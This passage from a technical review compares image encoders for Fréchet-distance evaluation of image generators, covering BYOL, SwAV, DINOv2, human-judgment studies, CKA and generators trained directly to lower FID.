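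It is hard to assess whether the new ranking is "more reasonable." When two encoders disagree about a pair of GANs, the disagreement alone doesn't show which is right. The claim therefore depends on how well the new ranking matches human judgment, and a match in some cases is weaker support than a match in general. Better transfer also doesn't guarantee better scores for generators. Researchers measure transfer mainly by classification accuracy, and a good classifier should give the same answer for a sharp photograph of a cat and a blurred one, while a good measure of image quality should score them differently.

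Later work mostly used SwAV to check FID results. *Ensembling Off-the-shelf Models for GAN Training* also reported the Fréchet distance on SwAV features, in case its pretrained discriminators had lowered FID without improving the images, and found consistent improvements there too. The check was sensible but not fully independent, because SwAV, like some of the networks in the discriminator, had learned from ImageNet photographs.

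*StudioGAN* (2022), a benchmark of many GANs, recomputed its results with SwAV. In one comparison, the Fréchet distance was 1.39 for SNGAN, 1.57 for SAGAN, 7.28 for the older DCGAN and 21.02 for WGAN. Precision and recall in the same feature space help explain DCGAN's result. Its precision was 0.77, compared with 0.86 for SNGAN, but its recall was 0.00, compared with 0.36. Most of DCGAN's images were close to some real image, but they covered almost none of the variety in the real set. These differences are so large that DCGAN would probably rank behind SNGAN with nearly any reasonable encoder. SNGAN and SAGAN differ by only 0.18, so comparing them would be a more demanding test.

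By 2023, researchers had turned to newer encoders. *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics* (2023), which compared scores with human judgments, recommended DINOv2. It also found that what a network encodes depends strongly on how it was trained. In 2026, Lee and Kim named CLIP and DINOv2 as their examples of other image encoders for the Fréchet distance.

BYOL never had a comparable period of use. SwAV's results are the closest substitute, but success with one self-supervised method is weak evidence for another, even when the network and the images are the same. *Self-supervised learning for zebrafish embryo phenotype evaluation* (2026) trained several methods from scratch on the same microscope images with the same ResNet-50 design. In linear evaluation, SwAV reached 82.7%, BYOL 77.7% and DINO 43.1%. DINO's training signal resembles BYOL's more than SwAV's does, but its accuracy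 was almost 35 points lower than BYOL's. The task was to classify embryos, so the ranking isn't direct evidence about judging generators, but it does show that assuming BYOL inherits SwAV's or DINOv2's strengths would be risky.

### Could training for invariance hide a generator's faults?

The most serious objection to BYOL concerns the two views. Training rewards the network for predicting one view from the other despite different crops, colours and amounts of blur. Several of these changes resemble things that generators get wrong:

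| Change between the two views | Fault that might go unnoticed |
|---|---|
| Random crop, resized | Missing or cut-off parts, objects at the wrong scale |
| Mirroring | Reversed lettering |
| Brightness, contrast, saturation, hue | A colour cast, washed-out or garish images |
| Removal of colour | Too little colour |
| Blur | Soft images without fine detail |

In the extreme case, blurring every generated image would leave all 2,048 features unchanged, so the Fréchet distance would stay the same even though anyone could see the blur. The objection also applies to SimCLR, MoCo, SwAV and DINO, which all compare altered views, but much less to MAE.

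Defenders of these encoders can reply that the score would use features from before the projector. The encoder outputs 2,048 numbers, which the projector reduces to 256, and the loss acts on those 256 or on the predictor's version of them. Around any given image, the features can therefore change slightly in at least 1,792 independent directions without affecting the projector's output. This leaves room for the encoder to record sharpness and colour, which the projector can then filter out. Grill's group also cites earlier evidence that training works better when the network predicts the projection instead of the features themselves. One plausible reason is that detail can then be discarded in the projector instead of the encoder.

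BYOL's features have room for more information than its projections, but that extra room may make little difference to the distance. It made little difference for pool3, which also has room for more information than the class scores.

BYOL has a further defence that contrastive methods lack. A contrastive loss compares the two views directly, so it can fall when the network drops whatever differs between them. By the variance argument above, dropping the blur in a view doesn't lower BYOL's loss, as long as the predictor can ignore it. Keeping the blur doesn't lower the loss either, because the blur in one view doesn't help predict the random blur in the other. Weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, may then cause this unused information to fade. An imperfect predictor and limited encoder capacity may also favour dropping it. The theory therefore suggests that BYOL pushes features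 towards invariance less strongly than SimCLR does, but it doesn't guarantee that they stay sensitive.

BYOL has some reason to encode properties of the original photograph that survive in both views. A photograph that was already soft, for example, stays soft in both views whatever blur the program adds, so its softness in one view can be partly predicted from the other. The same is true of colour only if the random changes to hue and saturation are small enough to leave traces of the original.

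Grill's group removed some of these changes from training and measured the effect on ImageNet accuracy:

| Changes used in training | BYOL | SimCLR |
|---|---|---|
| All | 72.5% | 67.9% |
| All except colour distortion | 63.4% | 45.7% |
| Random crops only | 59.4% | 40.3% |

SimCLR works less well without colour distortion because two crops of one photograph usually have similar colours, while different photographs usually don't. The network can then match most pairs by their colour histograms, and training does little to make it learn anything else. BYOL's training does more to preserve other features, because the online network has to predict everything in the target's output.

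This result suggests a way to build an encoder that should be sensitive to colour and blur, though it doesn't show that the standard BYOL encoder is. BYOL trained on crops alone isn't trained to treat a sharp image and a blurred one as equivalent, and it still classifies 59.4% of ImageNet photographs correctly, far more than SimCLR does under the same conditions. The 13.1-point loss in accuracy might matter little for judging generators. Cropping would remain a problem, because two crops of a hand may show different numbers of fingers, and the network is still trained to relate them.

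Even if the encoder keeps the information, it may have little effect on the Fréchet distance. Suppose one feature measures sharpness, with a standard deviation of 1, and a generator's images are soft enough to shift its mean by 3. That shift adds 9 to the distance. Now suppose training has shrunk the feature to a tenth of its original size. A classifier could still separate soft images from sharp ones equally well by multiplying the feature by 10. But the Fréchet formula doesn't rescale the features, so the shift is now 0.3 and adds only 0.09. A classifier's ability to recover blur from the features therefore doesn't show that blur will noticeably affect the distance, because the feature may vary too little.

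Cetin, Schesch and colleagues (2024), in *Facial Image Feature Analysis and its Specialization for Fréchet Distance and Neighborhoods*, came closer to a direct test, with SwAV instead of BYOL. They compared the CelebA-HQ portraits with 19 other sets of 5,000 images, including altered copies of the portraits, and rescaled the distances to compare encoders. With both SwAV and Inception-v3, upside-down copies of the portraits were surprisingly close to the originals, closer than the upright faces of FFHQ were. The distance was large with a network trained only on faces.

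The standard recipe mirrors images from left to right but doesn't turn them upside down, so invariance training is unlikely to explain SwAV's weak response. Labels can't explain it either, since SwAV was trained without them. However, SwAV and Inception-v3 both learn from ImageNet's photographs and average over positions at the end. Replacing a supervised encoder with a self-supervised one may therefore leave such blind spots in place.

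Inception-v3 was not insensitive in general, and in one test it was strangely sensitive. When Cetin's group erased small random patches from the portraits, the Inception-v3 distance rose above the distance between portraits and cars. On most of the 19 sets, the encoders gave similar rescaled distances on average. These experiments neither confirm nor refute the invariance objection, because the flip and the missing patches are not among the changes the network is trained to tolerate.

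An easy test would be to repeat Heusel's blur test on BYOL's features, BYOL's projections and Inception's pool3 features, adding colour casts and crops. This would show how much information about these distortions is lost in BYOL's encoder and whether the projector is responsible.

### Which BYOL, and on what scale?

A score needs one fixed encoder, and BYOL is a method that has produced many. Grill's group trained it with several sizes of network, and the choice affects the statistics as well as the features:

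| Encoder | Weights | ImageNet accuracy | Features |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | About 24 million | 74.3% | 2,048 |
| ResNet-50, twice as wide | 94 million | 77.4% | 4,096 |
| ResNet-200, twice as wide | 250 million | 79.6% | 4,096 |
| ResNet-50, four times as wide | 375 million | 78.6% | 8,192 |

The widest network has a covariance matrix with about 33.6 million distinct entries, 16 times as many as pool3. In the idealised case of uncorrelated features with a variance of 1, the average error from using 50,000 images is about 336 for this network, compared with about 21 for pool3. The ordinary ResNet-50 is less accurate on ImageNet but much easier to use for a Fréchet distance.

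Even two encoders of the same size may give different weight to the same differences, because BYOL's loss doesn't fix the scale of the features. If all the features grow by the same factor, the Fréchet distance grows but the loss stays practically the same, since the projector standardises the outputs of its first layer. That layer can also compensate for changes in the features' relative sizes, and those changes could alter the ranking of generators. How much each feature counts therefore depends partly on the starting weights and other details of training.

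The scale of Inception-v3's features is also arbitrary in principle, because the affine step after pool3 can absorb a change of scale, but nearly everyone agreed on one file of weights in 2017. BYOL has no agreed file, so a "BYOL distance" of 5 would be impossible to interpret without knowing exactly which file produced it. Dividing each result by the distance between two sets of real photographs would cancel the overall scale, but it would not change how much each feature counts relative to the others.

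The training images are another limitation. BYOL's main results come from encoders trained only on ImageNet, although Grill's group also trained one on Places365, a collection of scenes. An encoder trained on ImageNet without labels still learns mostly from photographs of the objects that ImageNet's makers chose. DINOv2's larger training set reduces this problem, at least for ordinary photographs.

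A team that reported a BYOL score alongside FID could still compare its results with older papers. But it would have few other BYOL scores to compare with its own until more teams used the same encoder, whereas SwAV and DINOv2 already have published results.

BYOL was trained on 224×224 patches, so keeping to that size would mean shrinking a 256×256 image instead of enlarging it, as Inception requires. Shrinking risks aliasing, so a BYOL score would need a fixed, properly filtered resizing step as well as a fixed weights file.

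## Which encoder agrees best with human judges?

What an encoder misses matters only if people would notice it. The largest comparison with human judges is *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics*, for which Stein, Cresswell and colleagues at Layer 6 AI collected about 207,000 judgments in 2023. They found that FID often ranked generators' realism differently than people did, and they recommended replacing Inception-v3 with DINOv2. Their data support dropping Inception more strongly than choosing DINOv2 over CLIP or MAE, and later comparisons complicate both conclusions.

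### How 1,036 people judged 41 generators

The group tested 13 generators trained on CIFAR-10, 11 on ImageNet, 9 on FFHQ faces and 8 on LSUN Bedroom. Most were GANs or diffusion models.

Each participant judged one generator. They saw its images one at a time, mixed with an equal number of real training images, and decided whether each was real or generated. The first 40 images were practice, and the next 200 counted. Participants had no time limit and learned the right answer after every decision. At least 25 people judged each generator.

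The *human error rate* is the share of images that people misclassify as real or generated. If people can't tell the difference, they can only guess, and the rate is 50%. The best CIFAR-10 generator reached 43.7%, but no ImageNet generator exceeded 33.0%. A generator's rate doesn't depend on which other generators were tested, so later studies can add new ones without repeating the old tests.

The error rate includes real photographs that people mistook for fakes, and how often this happens depends on the generator. People rejected 15.5% of the real ImageNet photographs when these were mixed with images from BigGAN, an older GAN, but 32.9% when the images came from the most convincing generator, even though the photographs came from the same pool of 2,000 both times. The rate therefore measures how well people can tell a generator's images from real ones. It doesn't measure variety, since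 a generator can leave out much of the variety in real images and still fool people.

Salimans and colleagues found in 2016 that giving annotators feedback changed their results drastically. Stein's group deliberately gave feedback so that people would be as accurate as possible, and expected most of the learning to happen during the practice images. In preliminary experiments, error rates did not differ significantly between the first and second halves of the test.

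### FID's preference for GANs

People found diffusion models significantly more realistic than GANs on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and bedrooms. On faces there was no significant difference, but only one diffusion model took part. FID often reversed the order:

| Dataset | Generator | Kind | FID | FD-DINOv2 | Human error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | StyleGAN-XL | GAN | 2.91 | 215 | 15.3% |
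| ImageNet | DiT | Diffusion | 2.80 | 79 | 28.6% |
| ImageNet | BigGAN | GAN | 7.94 | 401 | 15.8% |
| ImageNet | ADM | Diffusion | 11.84 | 203 | 26.6% |
| Bedrooms | Diffusion-Projected GAN | GAN | 1.79 | 548 | 14.8% |
| Bedrooms | ADM | Diffusion | 2.20 | 60 | 38.7% |
| Faces | Projected GAN | GAN | 3.46 | 592 | 12.0% |
| Faces | InsGen | GAN | 3.46 | 436 | 25.5% |

FID and human judges disagree most on the bedroom generators. Diffusion-Projected GAN has a slightly better FID than ADM, although people misclassified far more images in ADM's test. With DINOv2 features, ADM's distance is about a ninth of Diffusion-Projected GAN's.

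Leaked ImageNet features probably explain some of this, since StyleGAN-XL builds on the same method as Projected GANs. But BigGAN's discriminator has no pretrained classifier, and FID still ranks BigGAN above ADM on ImageNet, while people judge ADM to be better. The problem also appears when comparing GANs with each other. The two face generators are both GANs and have the same FID, but one fooled people about twice as often as the other.

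### Nine encoders compared

The group computed the Fréchet distance with nine encoders. Inception-v3, SwAV, CLIP, DINOv2 and MAE appeared in earlier sections. *ConvNeXt* is a modern classifier trained on a larger version of ImageNet with more classes. *SimCLRv2* is a later version of SimCLR, and *data2vec* learns to predict a network's features for a whole image from a partly hidden copy of it. *DreamSim* combines three networks, with features that researchers adjusted to match people's judgments of which images look alike.

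The table gives the correlation between the generators' distances and their human error rates. A lower distance should go with a higher error rate, so −1 would be perfect agreement. A positive number means the encoder tends to assign lower distances to generators whose images people find less realistic.

| Encoder | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | Faces | Bedrooms | Last three pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
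| Inception-v3 | −0.96 | +0.37 | −0.61 | −0.15 | −0.24 |
| ConvNeXt | −0.98 | −0.46 | −0.35 | −0.69 | −0.45 |
| SwAV | −0.95 | −0.16 | −0.63 | −0.52 | −0.23 |
| SimCLRv2 | −0.37 | +0.52 | −0.54 | +0.19 | −0.07 |
| CLIP | −0.98 | −0.70 | −0.72 | −0.96 | −0.49 |
| DreamSim | −0.95 | −0.01 | −0.74 | −0.90 | −0.52 |
| DINOv2 | −0.98 | −0.77 | −0.48 | −0.92 | −0.75 |
| MAE | −0.75 | −0.70 | −0.76 | −0.80 | −0.43 |
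| data2vec | −0.97 | −0.57 | −0.66 | −0.84 | −0.49 |

Inception agrees with human judges on CIFAR-10, as do most other encoders. The CIFAR-10 generators range in FID from 1.79 to 48.29, and almost any encoder can tell such different generators apart. On ImageNet, the dataset Inception-v3 was trained on, its correlation with human judgments has the wrong sign, meaning that it tends to give better scores to generators that people rate worse.

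DINOv2 has the strongest correlation on ImageNet and a clear lead when the generators from the last three datasets are pooled. Pooling favors an encoder whose distances are roughly comparable across datasets, which is convenient but makes no difference when comparing two face generators. Averaging the separate correlations for the three datasets gives −0.79 for CLIP, −0.75 for MAE and −0.72 for DINOv2.

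These differences are too small to rank the three. With 11 generators, the 95% confidence interval for DINOv2's −0.77 runs from about −0.3 to −0.9, which easily includes the ImageNet results of CLIP and MAE. Stein's group counted a correlation as strong if its absolute value was at least 0.5 and it was statistically significant. CLIP and MAE meet that standard on all four datasets, while DINOv2 fails it on faces.

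A single generator, Efficient-VDVAE, accounts for most of Inception's apparent success on faces. It is a variational autoencoder, a type of generator that learns to compress images and then reconstruct them. Its human error rate was 8.8%, compared with 21.5% for StyleGAN2-ADA. DINOv2 gave the two almost the same distance, 514 and 515, while Inception separated them, with FIDs of 34.88 and 5.30. Without Efficient-VDVAE, the correlation on faces weakens to about −0.24 for Inception and −0.33 for DINOv2.

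The ImageNet result also depends partly on one generator, a second version of DiT with much stronger *guidance*. This setting makes each image fit its class better but reduces variety. Without this generator, Inception's correlation falls from +0.37 to about zero, while DINOv2's stays at about −0.75. So the evidence that Inception scores less realistic ImageNet generators better is weak, but its scores still don't identify the more realistic ones.

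### SwAV, SimCLR and what they suggest about BYOL

SwAV did poorly, although Morozov and colleagues had proposed it as a replacement for Inception. Their argument concerned datasets unlike ImageNet, and SwAV did beat Inception on two such datasets, faces and bedrooms. But its lead on faces was only 0.02, and neither correlation was statistically significant.

BYOL was not among the nine encoders. The weak results of SwAV and SimCLRv2, its closest relatives in the study, suggest that the standard BYOL encoder might also do poorly.

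The researchers also tested the nine encoders on patch comparisons from Zhang's group, in which people chose the altered patch that looked closer to the original. SimCLRv2 agreed least with people's choices, and MAE and data2vec agreed most. SimCLRv2's result fits the worry that BYOL's training, which is similar to SimCLRv2's, makes its features less sensitive to visible damage.

The study can't show which part of an encoder's design matters most. CLIP, DINOv2, MAE and data2vec all did fairly well, and all four are large *vision transformers*, networks that cut an image into patches and let every patch influence every other. Inception, ConvNeXt, SwAV and SimCLRv2 are convolutional. The study included no vision transformer trained only on labels, so the transformers' advantage could come from the type of network, its size or the lack of labels. A larger collection of photographs doesn't seem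 necessary, because MAE learned from the ordinary ImageNet images.

### The case for DINOv2 ViT-L/14

The researchers recommend one version of DINOv2, called ViT-L/14 because it is a large vision transformer that uses patches of 14×14 pixels. One reason is its result on ImageNet, which they consider particularly important as the most complex of the four datasets. Another comes from heatmaps of the regions that most affect the Fréchet distance, made with the method that Kynkäänniemi and colleagues had used for FID:

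| Encoder | Regions that most affect the distance |
|---|---|
| Inception-v3, ConvNeXt | Often one object, matching the predicted class; usually not the face in a portrait |
| SwAV, SimCLRv2 | Often miss important parts; SwAV overlaps most with the classifiers |
| CLIP | A few main features, such as eyes, lips or a bed |
| DINOv2 | The structure of the whole image, including its important objects |
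| MAE, data2vec | Textures and shapes across the image, with less weight on the main object |

ConvNeXt's heatmaps suggest that a newer classifier with more classes doesn't fix Inception's problem. The researchers think DINOv2's heatmaps best balance important objects and everything else. That seems sensible, but it is based on a limited number of pictures. On faces, CLIP focused narrowly on eyes and lips and agreed better with human judges than DINOv2, whose focus was wider.

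Agreement with human judges also depends on the size of the encoder. In tests on the ImageNet generators, small versions of CLIP agreed with people much less than large ones, and the smallest DINOv2 also did worse than the larger ones. On a single Titan V graphics card, extracting features from 50,000 images took about 4 minutes with the base vision transformer, 15 with the large one and 85 with the giant one. The large DINOv2 gave nearly the same results as the giant. The researchers suggest using the base version to track a generator during training and the large one for the final score.

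DINOv2 also needs fewer images. In a test with DiT, the DINOv2 distance at 20,000 images had the same relative error as the Inception distance at 50,000. The group still recommends 50,000 for consistency with FID.

Changing the encoder mattered more than changing the formula. Chong and Forsyth's sample-size correction to FID barely changed the ranking of the generators. Precision, which is supposed to measure realism, was less useful than the Fréchet distance. With DINOv2 features and the three datasets pooled, its correlation with human error was 0.40, compared with 0.59 for recall, which is supposed to measure variety. Precision apparently measures more than realism, and recall more than variety.

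### Could variety explain the disagreement?

The Fréchet distance depends on both realism and variety, but human error rate measures only realism. If the most realistic generators produced less varied images, they would deserve a worse FID.

Stein's group tested this with the Vendi score, which estimates how many effectively different images a set contains. It starts from a table K of the similarities between all pairs among n images, with 1 on the diagonal. If λ₁ to λₙ are the eigenvalues of K/n, the score is

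exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ).

If all the images have identical features, the score is 1. If no two have anything in common, it is n.

They computed the score separately for each ImageNet class, using 100 images per class and DINOv2 features. Real photographs averaged 15.9, the ordinary DiT 14.2 and the strongly guided DiT 5.6, which matched the visible loss of variety. The score for all classes together was misleading because it mostly reflects differences between classes. On Inception features, it was higher for the guided DiT (129.9) than for the ordinary one (89.0).

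A lack of variety did not explain FID's ranking. GigaGAN, another GAN, matched the real photographs' variety within classes less closely than most of the diffusion models did, yet it had a better FID than most of them. This test is weakened by measuring variety with DINOv2, the encoder it helps to justify. However, the guided DiT also had less variety within classes when measured with Inception and CLIP features.

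The two versions of DiT also show how differently the distances treat variety:

| Measure | DiT | DiT with strong guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Human error rate | 28.6% | 33.0% |
| Vendi score within classes | 14.2 | 5.6 |
| FID | 2.80 | 17.24 |
| FD-DINOv2 | 79 | 99 |

Guidance made the images more convincing and much less varied. FID rose about sixfold, while FD-DINOv2 rose by only a quarter. The researchers acknowledge that FD-DINOv2 gives more weight to realism than to variety. This helps it agree with a test that measures only realism, but it could be a drawback for someone who needs a generator to cover a whole dataset.

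They also checked whether people had mistaken unusual images for fakes, since that would penalise varied generators. For 2,000 real images per dataset, they compared the share of people who called each image fake with a measure of how isolated it was in feature space. The two were practically unrelated on ImageNet and faces. The correlations on bedrooms and CIFAR-10 were small and came mainly from computer-rendered scenes and low-quality pictures in those datasets.

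### Could copied training images explain it?

A generator that stored photographs and reproduced them would fool people and get a low distance from the training set. To look for copies, the researchers found the training image closest in pixels to each generated image. They divided that distance by the average distance from the training image to its own nearest neighbours in the training set. A very small ratio means the generated image is suspiciously close to one particular photograph.

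Most of the CIFAR-10 generators had copied some images exactly. The group found no conclusive evidence of exact copying on the other three datasets, though some ImageNet and bedroom images closely resembled a training photograph without matching it pixel by pixel. Fewer than 0.5% of DiT's images resembled one this closely. Copying therefore can't explain DINOv2's results on ImageNet, but the test wouldn't have caught a generator that combined pieces of several photographs.

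Automatic scores meant to detect copying of training images were unreliable. Two of them gave similar results when the researchers replaced the training images with test images, which the generators had never seen. The Fréchet distance isn't designed to detect copying, whichever encoder is used, so the researchers recommend reporting a separate check for it.

### Another group of judges, and CKA

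Yang and colleagues reached a different result in the same year. They kept six encoders that resisted their top-class matching and were not too similar: ConvNeXt, RepVGG, SwAV, CLIP and two vision transformers, one trained with labels and one with a version of MoCo. They also replaced the Fréchet distance with centered kernel alignment (CKA), for which higher scores are better.

CKA starts from two tables. K records how similar each real image is to every other real image, and L does the same for the generated ones. If H is the matrix that centres each table, the comparison is

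HSIC(K, L) = Tr(KHLH)/(n − 1)²,

CKA = HSIC(K, L)/√(HSIC(K, K) · HSIC(L, L)).

CKA lies between 0 and 1, and the researchers multiply it by 100. Because the scale is the same for every encoder, they can average the scores across encoders, which would make little sense for Fréchet distances. CKA also changed little when they used only 5,000 generated images.

CKA is harder to interpret for this purpose, though. Researchers commonly use it to compare how two networks represent the same images, so row 1 of both tables refers to the same image. Real photographs and generated images have no such natural pairing.

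The group asked 100 people to judge whether images looked photorealistic. On ImageNet, the average CKA put 12 generators in the same order as people did, apart from ties. But FID did almost as well, with a rank correlation of about 0.95. It clearly misplaced only one generator, a class-conditional version of a GAN called ICGAN, which it ranked fourth from last and people ranked last.

FID did worse in some closer comparisons. It ranked Projected GAN above StyleGAN2 on faces (3.39 to 3.66, where lower is better), but people chose StyleGAN2's images 55% of the time. On churches, it ranked Projected GAN above Aided-GAN (1.59 to 1.72), but people chose Aided-GAN's images 57% of the time. The average CKA matched people's preferences in both cases. However, these majorities are small, and the average CKA scores on faces differed only slightly (91.61 to 91.41). The MoCo transformer ranked Projected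 GAN higher on faces.

These results don't show whether the new encoders or the new formula helped. The paper compares Fréchet distances from the six encoders for three ImageNet generators, and all six rank the generators in the same order as FID.

### Why the human judges disagreed

The two studies tested several of the same ImageNet generators, and their participants disagreed about them:

| Generator | Kind | Human error rate (Stein's group) | Called photorealistic (Yang's group) |
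|---|---|---|---|
| ADM | Diffusion | 26.6% | 45% |
| ADM with guidance | Diffusion | 24.8% | 57% |
| GigaGAN | GAN | 21.2% | 65% |
| StyleGAN-XL | GAN | 15.3% | 67% |
| DiT | Diffusion | 28.6% | 67% |

StyleGAN-XL ties for first place with one group of human judges and comes last with the other, so an encoder that agreed perfectly with one group would have to disagree with the other.

The tasks probably explain much of this. Stein's group trained people to recognise one generator's images, so a recurring flaw would let them identify those images. The group criticised the other study because its participants had no training and didn't know the real dataset, which left them to decide what "photorealistic" meant. The objection is fair if the goal is to measure how closely a generator matches its training images. But most people who see generated images are also untrained, and their first impressions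 may matter more for some uses.

Both groups of people found Projected GAN's faces less convincing than those of StyleGAN2 and InsGen, so the evidence against FID is stronger for Projected GAN than for GANs in general.

### Is it the encoder or the formula?

CMMD, a score that Jayasumana and colleagues proposed in 2024, also differs from FID in two ways. It replaces Inception with CLIP, and the Fréchet distance with maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), the type of distance that KID uses. If CMMD matches human judgments better than FID does, that alone doesn't show which change was responsible.

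The 2023 data allow a rough separation, because Stein's group computed both the Fréchet distance and KID's version of MMD with each encoder. The correlations with human error over the three pooled datasets were:

| Formula | Inception-v3 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Fréchet distance | −0.24 | −0.49 |
| MMD, as in KID | −0.19 | −0.48 |

Changing the encoder roughly doubles the correlation with human judgments, but the formula hardly affects it. A different kernel (the rule for measuring how similar two images' features are) could give another result. But the faces that Kynkäänniemi and colleagues selected lowered KID as well as FID, which also suggests that a new formula on Inception features wouldn't be enough.

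### When Inception beat DINOv2

In one comparison, FID agrees with human judges better than FD-DINOv2 does. In *Anomaly Score*, Hwang, Lee and Lee (2023) reused the human error rates from the Layer 6 study and found that their correlation was −0.71 with FID and −0.54 with FD-DINOv2.

Their comparison pools 31 generators trained on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and faces. It leaves out the bedroom generators, where DINOv2 had done very well and Inception badly, and the strongly guided DiT, which had hurt Inception's result. Twelve of the 31 were trained on CIFAR-10, where even Inception separates the good generators from the bad.

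Pooling the datasets also lowers DINOv2's correlation with human judgments, because CIFAR-10's tiny images are easier to mistake for real ones. An FD-DINOv2 of 358 corresponded to a human error rate of 33.6% on CIFAR-10, but one of 393 corresponded to only 17.3% on faces. This difference counts as disagreement with people in the pooled correlation, even though it doesn't affect the ranking within either dataset.

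The distances published by Stein's group for the same 31 generators give a much smaller gap, with correlations of about −0.56 for Inception and −0.52 for DINOv2. Adding the eight bedroom generators reverses the order, with about −0.49 for Inception and −0.55 for DINOv2. Hwang and colleagues used 10,000 images per generator instead of 50,000, which may explain some of why their figures differ. They also note that Inception does poorly on ImageNet, and use DINOv2 for most of their comparisons with the Fréchet distance.

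Their own score instead compares real and generated images by the distribution of two measurements. The first is how sharply the path of an image's features bends as noise is added in small steps. The second is how far the features move after a small change to the image designed to move them as far as possible. With this formula, DINOv2 reached −0.81 and Inception −0.54, so the better encoder depended on the formula as well as on the generators.

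The best encoder for the anomaly score also varied by dataset. DINOv2 gave a correlation of −0.98 on CIFAR-10, but the best result on ImageNet was only −0.30, from a small ConvNeXt. With ResNet-50, the correlation on ImageNet was +0.45, so the score tended to favour the less realistic generators.

### How far the results apply to newer generators

All of these generators date from 2023 or earlier. The lowest reported FID among the ImageNet generators in the Layer 6 study was 2.26, while the best new ones have reported FIDs of about 1.1. The correlations are therefore weak evidence of whether an encoder can rank today's leading generators, which differ much less than DiT and BigGAN do.

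The study also left out text-to-image generators and specialised images such as medical scans. Stein's group say it is an open question whether their recommendation applies to medical or astronomical images, where an untrained person's judgment of realism may not be the right standard.

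## What happens when a generator is trained to score well in one feature space?

For most of FID's history, researchers lowered it indirectly, by trying new designs and keeping the ones that scored better. In 2026, several groups began training generators to minimize FID directly. This also tests the encoder, because training rewards any change that lowers the distance, whether or not the images look better. Researchers can then check the results with other encoders and human judges.

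Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026) present FD-loss in *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation*. (They are a different group from the Yang and colleagues who proposed CKA scores in 2023.) With Inception features, FD-loss lowered FID on ImageNet to 0.72, well below the score of any earlier generator in their comparison. The improvement was much smaller when measured with other encoders.

### Many images for the statistics, one batch for the gradient

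Every operation in the Fréchet formula is differentiable, so a program can calculate how a small change to each generated image would change the distance. But a reliable estimate takes about 50,000 images, and computing gradients through all of them at every training step would take far too much memory. A typical batch has only about 1,000 images. When Yang's group calculated the distance from a batch of 1,024 alone, FID rose from 3.31 to 3.84.

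FD-loss uses many images for the statistics but computes gradients only through the current batch. One version keeps a queue of features from recently generated images. Each new batch joins the queue, the oldest features drop out, and the program uses the whole queue to calculate the distance. With a queue of 50,000 images, FID fell to 0.89.

The other version stores no individual features. It keeps a running mean m′ and a running table M of the average product of each pair of features, and updates both with every batch:

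m′ ← βm′ + (1 − β)m_batch,

M ← βM + (1 − β)M_batch.

The covariance is then C′ = M − m′m′ᵀ. With β = 0.999, the current batch supplies 0.1% of the statistics and all of the gradient. This version reached an FID of 0.81 and became the default.

Queues longer than 100,000 images gave worse results. The researchers attribute this to stale features, which come from earlier states of the generator. Staleness can't be the whole explanation, because the running average worked better even though its features were older on average. With β = 0.999, their average age is about 1,000 batches, compared with about 240 in a queue of 500,000 images.

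Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Distributional Training for One-Step Visual Generation*, show that the gradient pushes each image's features towards the point where the best pairing of the two Gaussians would move them. Suppose a feature has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in real images, but mean 1 and standard deviation 2 in generated ones. The pairing moves a generated value z to (z − 1)/2. An image with a value of 3 is pushed towards 1, while an image with a value of −1 gets no push because the pairing leaves that value unchanged. Backpropagation carries these pushes through the frozen encoder to the generator's weights.

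FD-loss starts from a generator that someone has already trained. It needs the real images only once, to calculate their mean and covariance.

### FDr and FDr6

To compare results across encoders, Yang and colleagues divide each distance by the one that real photographs get. ImageNet has a validation set of 50,000 photographs that are not in the training set. For a given encoder,

FDr = FD(generated images, training set) / FD(validation images, training set).

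FDr divides the generated images' distance from the training set by the validation photographs' distance from it. Validation photographs therefore score 1, and an FDr of 2 means the generated images are twice as far away. FDr6 averages this ratio over six encoders: Inception-v3, ConvNeXt-v2, DINOv2, MAE, CLIP and SigLIP2 (another image-text encoder).

The researchers read an FDr of 2 as "perceptually twice as far", but the formula doesn't justify the word "perceptually". The ratio also depends on the number of images, because part of the divisor is sampling error.

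*AdvFD* and Zhang's paper list the validation distance for MAE as 0.04, but the published ratios imply about 0.043. Dividing by the rounded figure would make MAE ratios about 7% too high.

### One generator, seven training targets

The most informative experiment uses pMF-B, a small generator that produces a 256×256 image in a single pass. Yang's group trained separate copies to score well under each of five encoders and two combinations of encoders. Each copy was trained for the equivalent of 50 passes through ImageNet. "SIM" stands for SigLIP2, Inception and MAE together. The first six number columns each give FDr under a different encoder.

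| Trained on | Inception | ConvNeXt | DINOv2 | MAE | SigLIP2 | CLIP | FDr6 | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 1.98 | 1.93 | 10.13 | 13.81 | 31.03 | 23.30 | 13.70 | 3.31 |
| Inception | 0.48 | 1.26 | 7.52 | 8.51 | 26.02 | 21.07 | 10.81 | 0.81 |
| ConvNeXt | 0.98 | 0.34 | 4.93 | 7.48 | 17.38 | 19.66 | 8.46 | 1.64 |
| DINOv2 | 2.91 | 2.14 | 2.11 | 10.88 | 16.92 | 15.83 | 8.47 | 4.89 |
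| MAE | 3.83 | 1.92 | 5.30 | 1.11 | 14.44 | 13.19 | 6.63 | 6.42 |
| SigLIP2 | 4.60 | 2.69 | 4.27 | 9.09 | 3.61 | 10.84 | 5.85 | 7.71 |
| SigLIP2 + Inception | 0.53 | 0.95 | 4.99 | 8.66 | 6.83 | 13.75 | 5.95 | 0.89 |
| SIM | 0.56 | 0.85 | 4.65 | 2.36 | 6.94 | 9.81 | 4.20 | 0.94 |

Each version trained on a single encoder scores best with that encoder. Training on Inception cut the Inception distance by 76%, but the CLIP distance by only 10% and the SigLIP2 distance by 16%. Similarly, selecting faces in the earlier experiment lowered FID by two thirds but the CLIP distance by only 4%. However, training on Inception lowered all five other distances, and the researchers found the images better than before, so some of the improvement was real.

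Training on SigLIP2 had the opposite effect on FID, raising it from 3.31 to 7.71. A team that relied on FID would have discarded this version. But scores computed with DINOv2, MAE and CLIP improved greatly, and FDr6 fell from 13.70 to 5.85. The ConvNeXt score got worse, as FID did.

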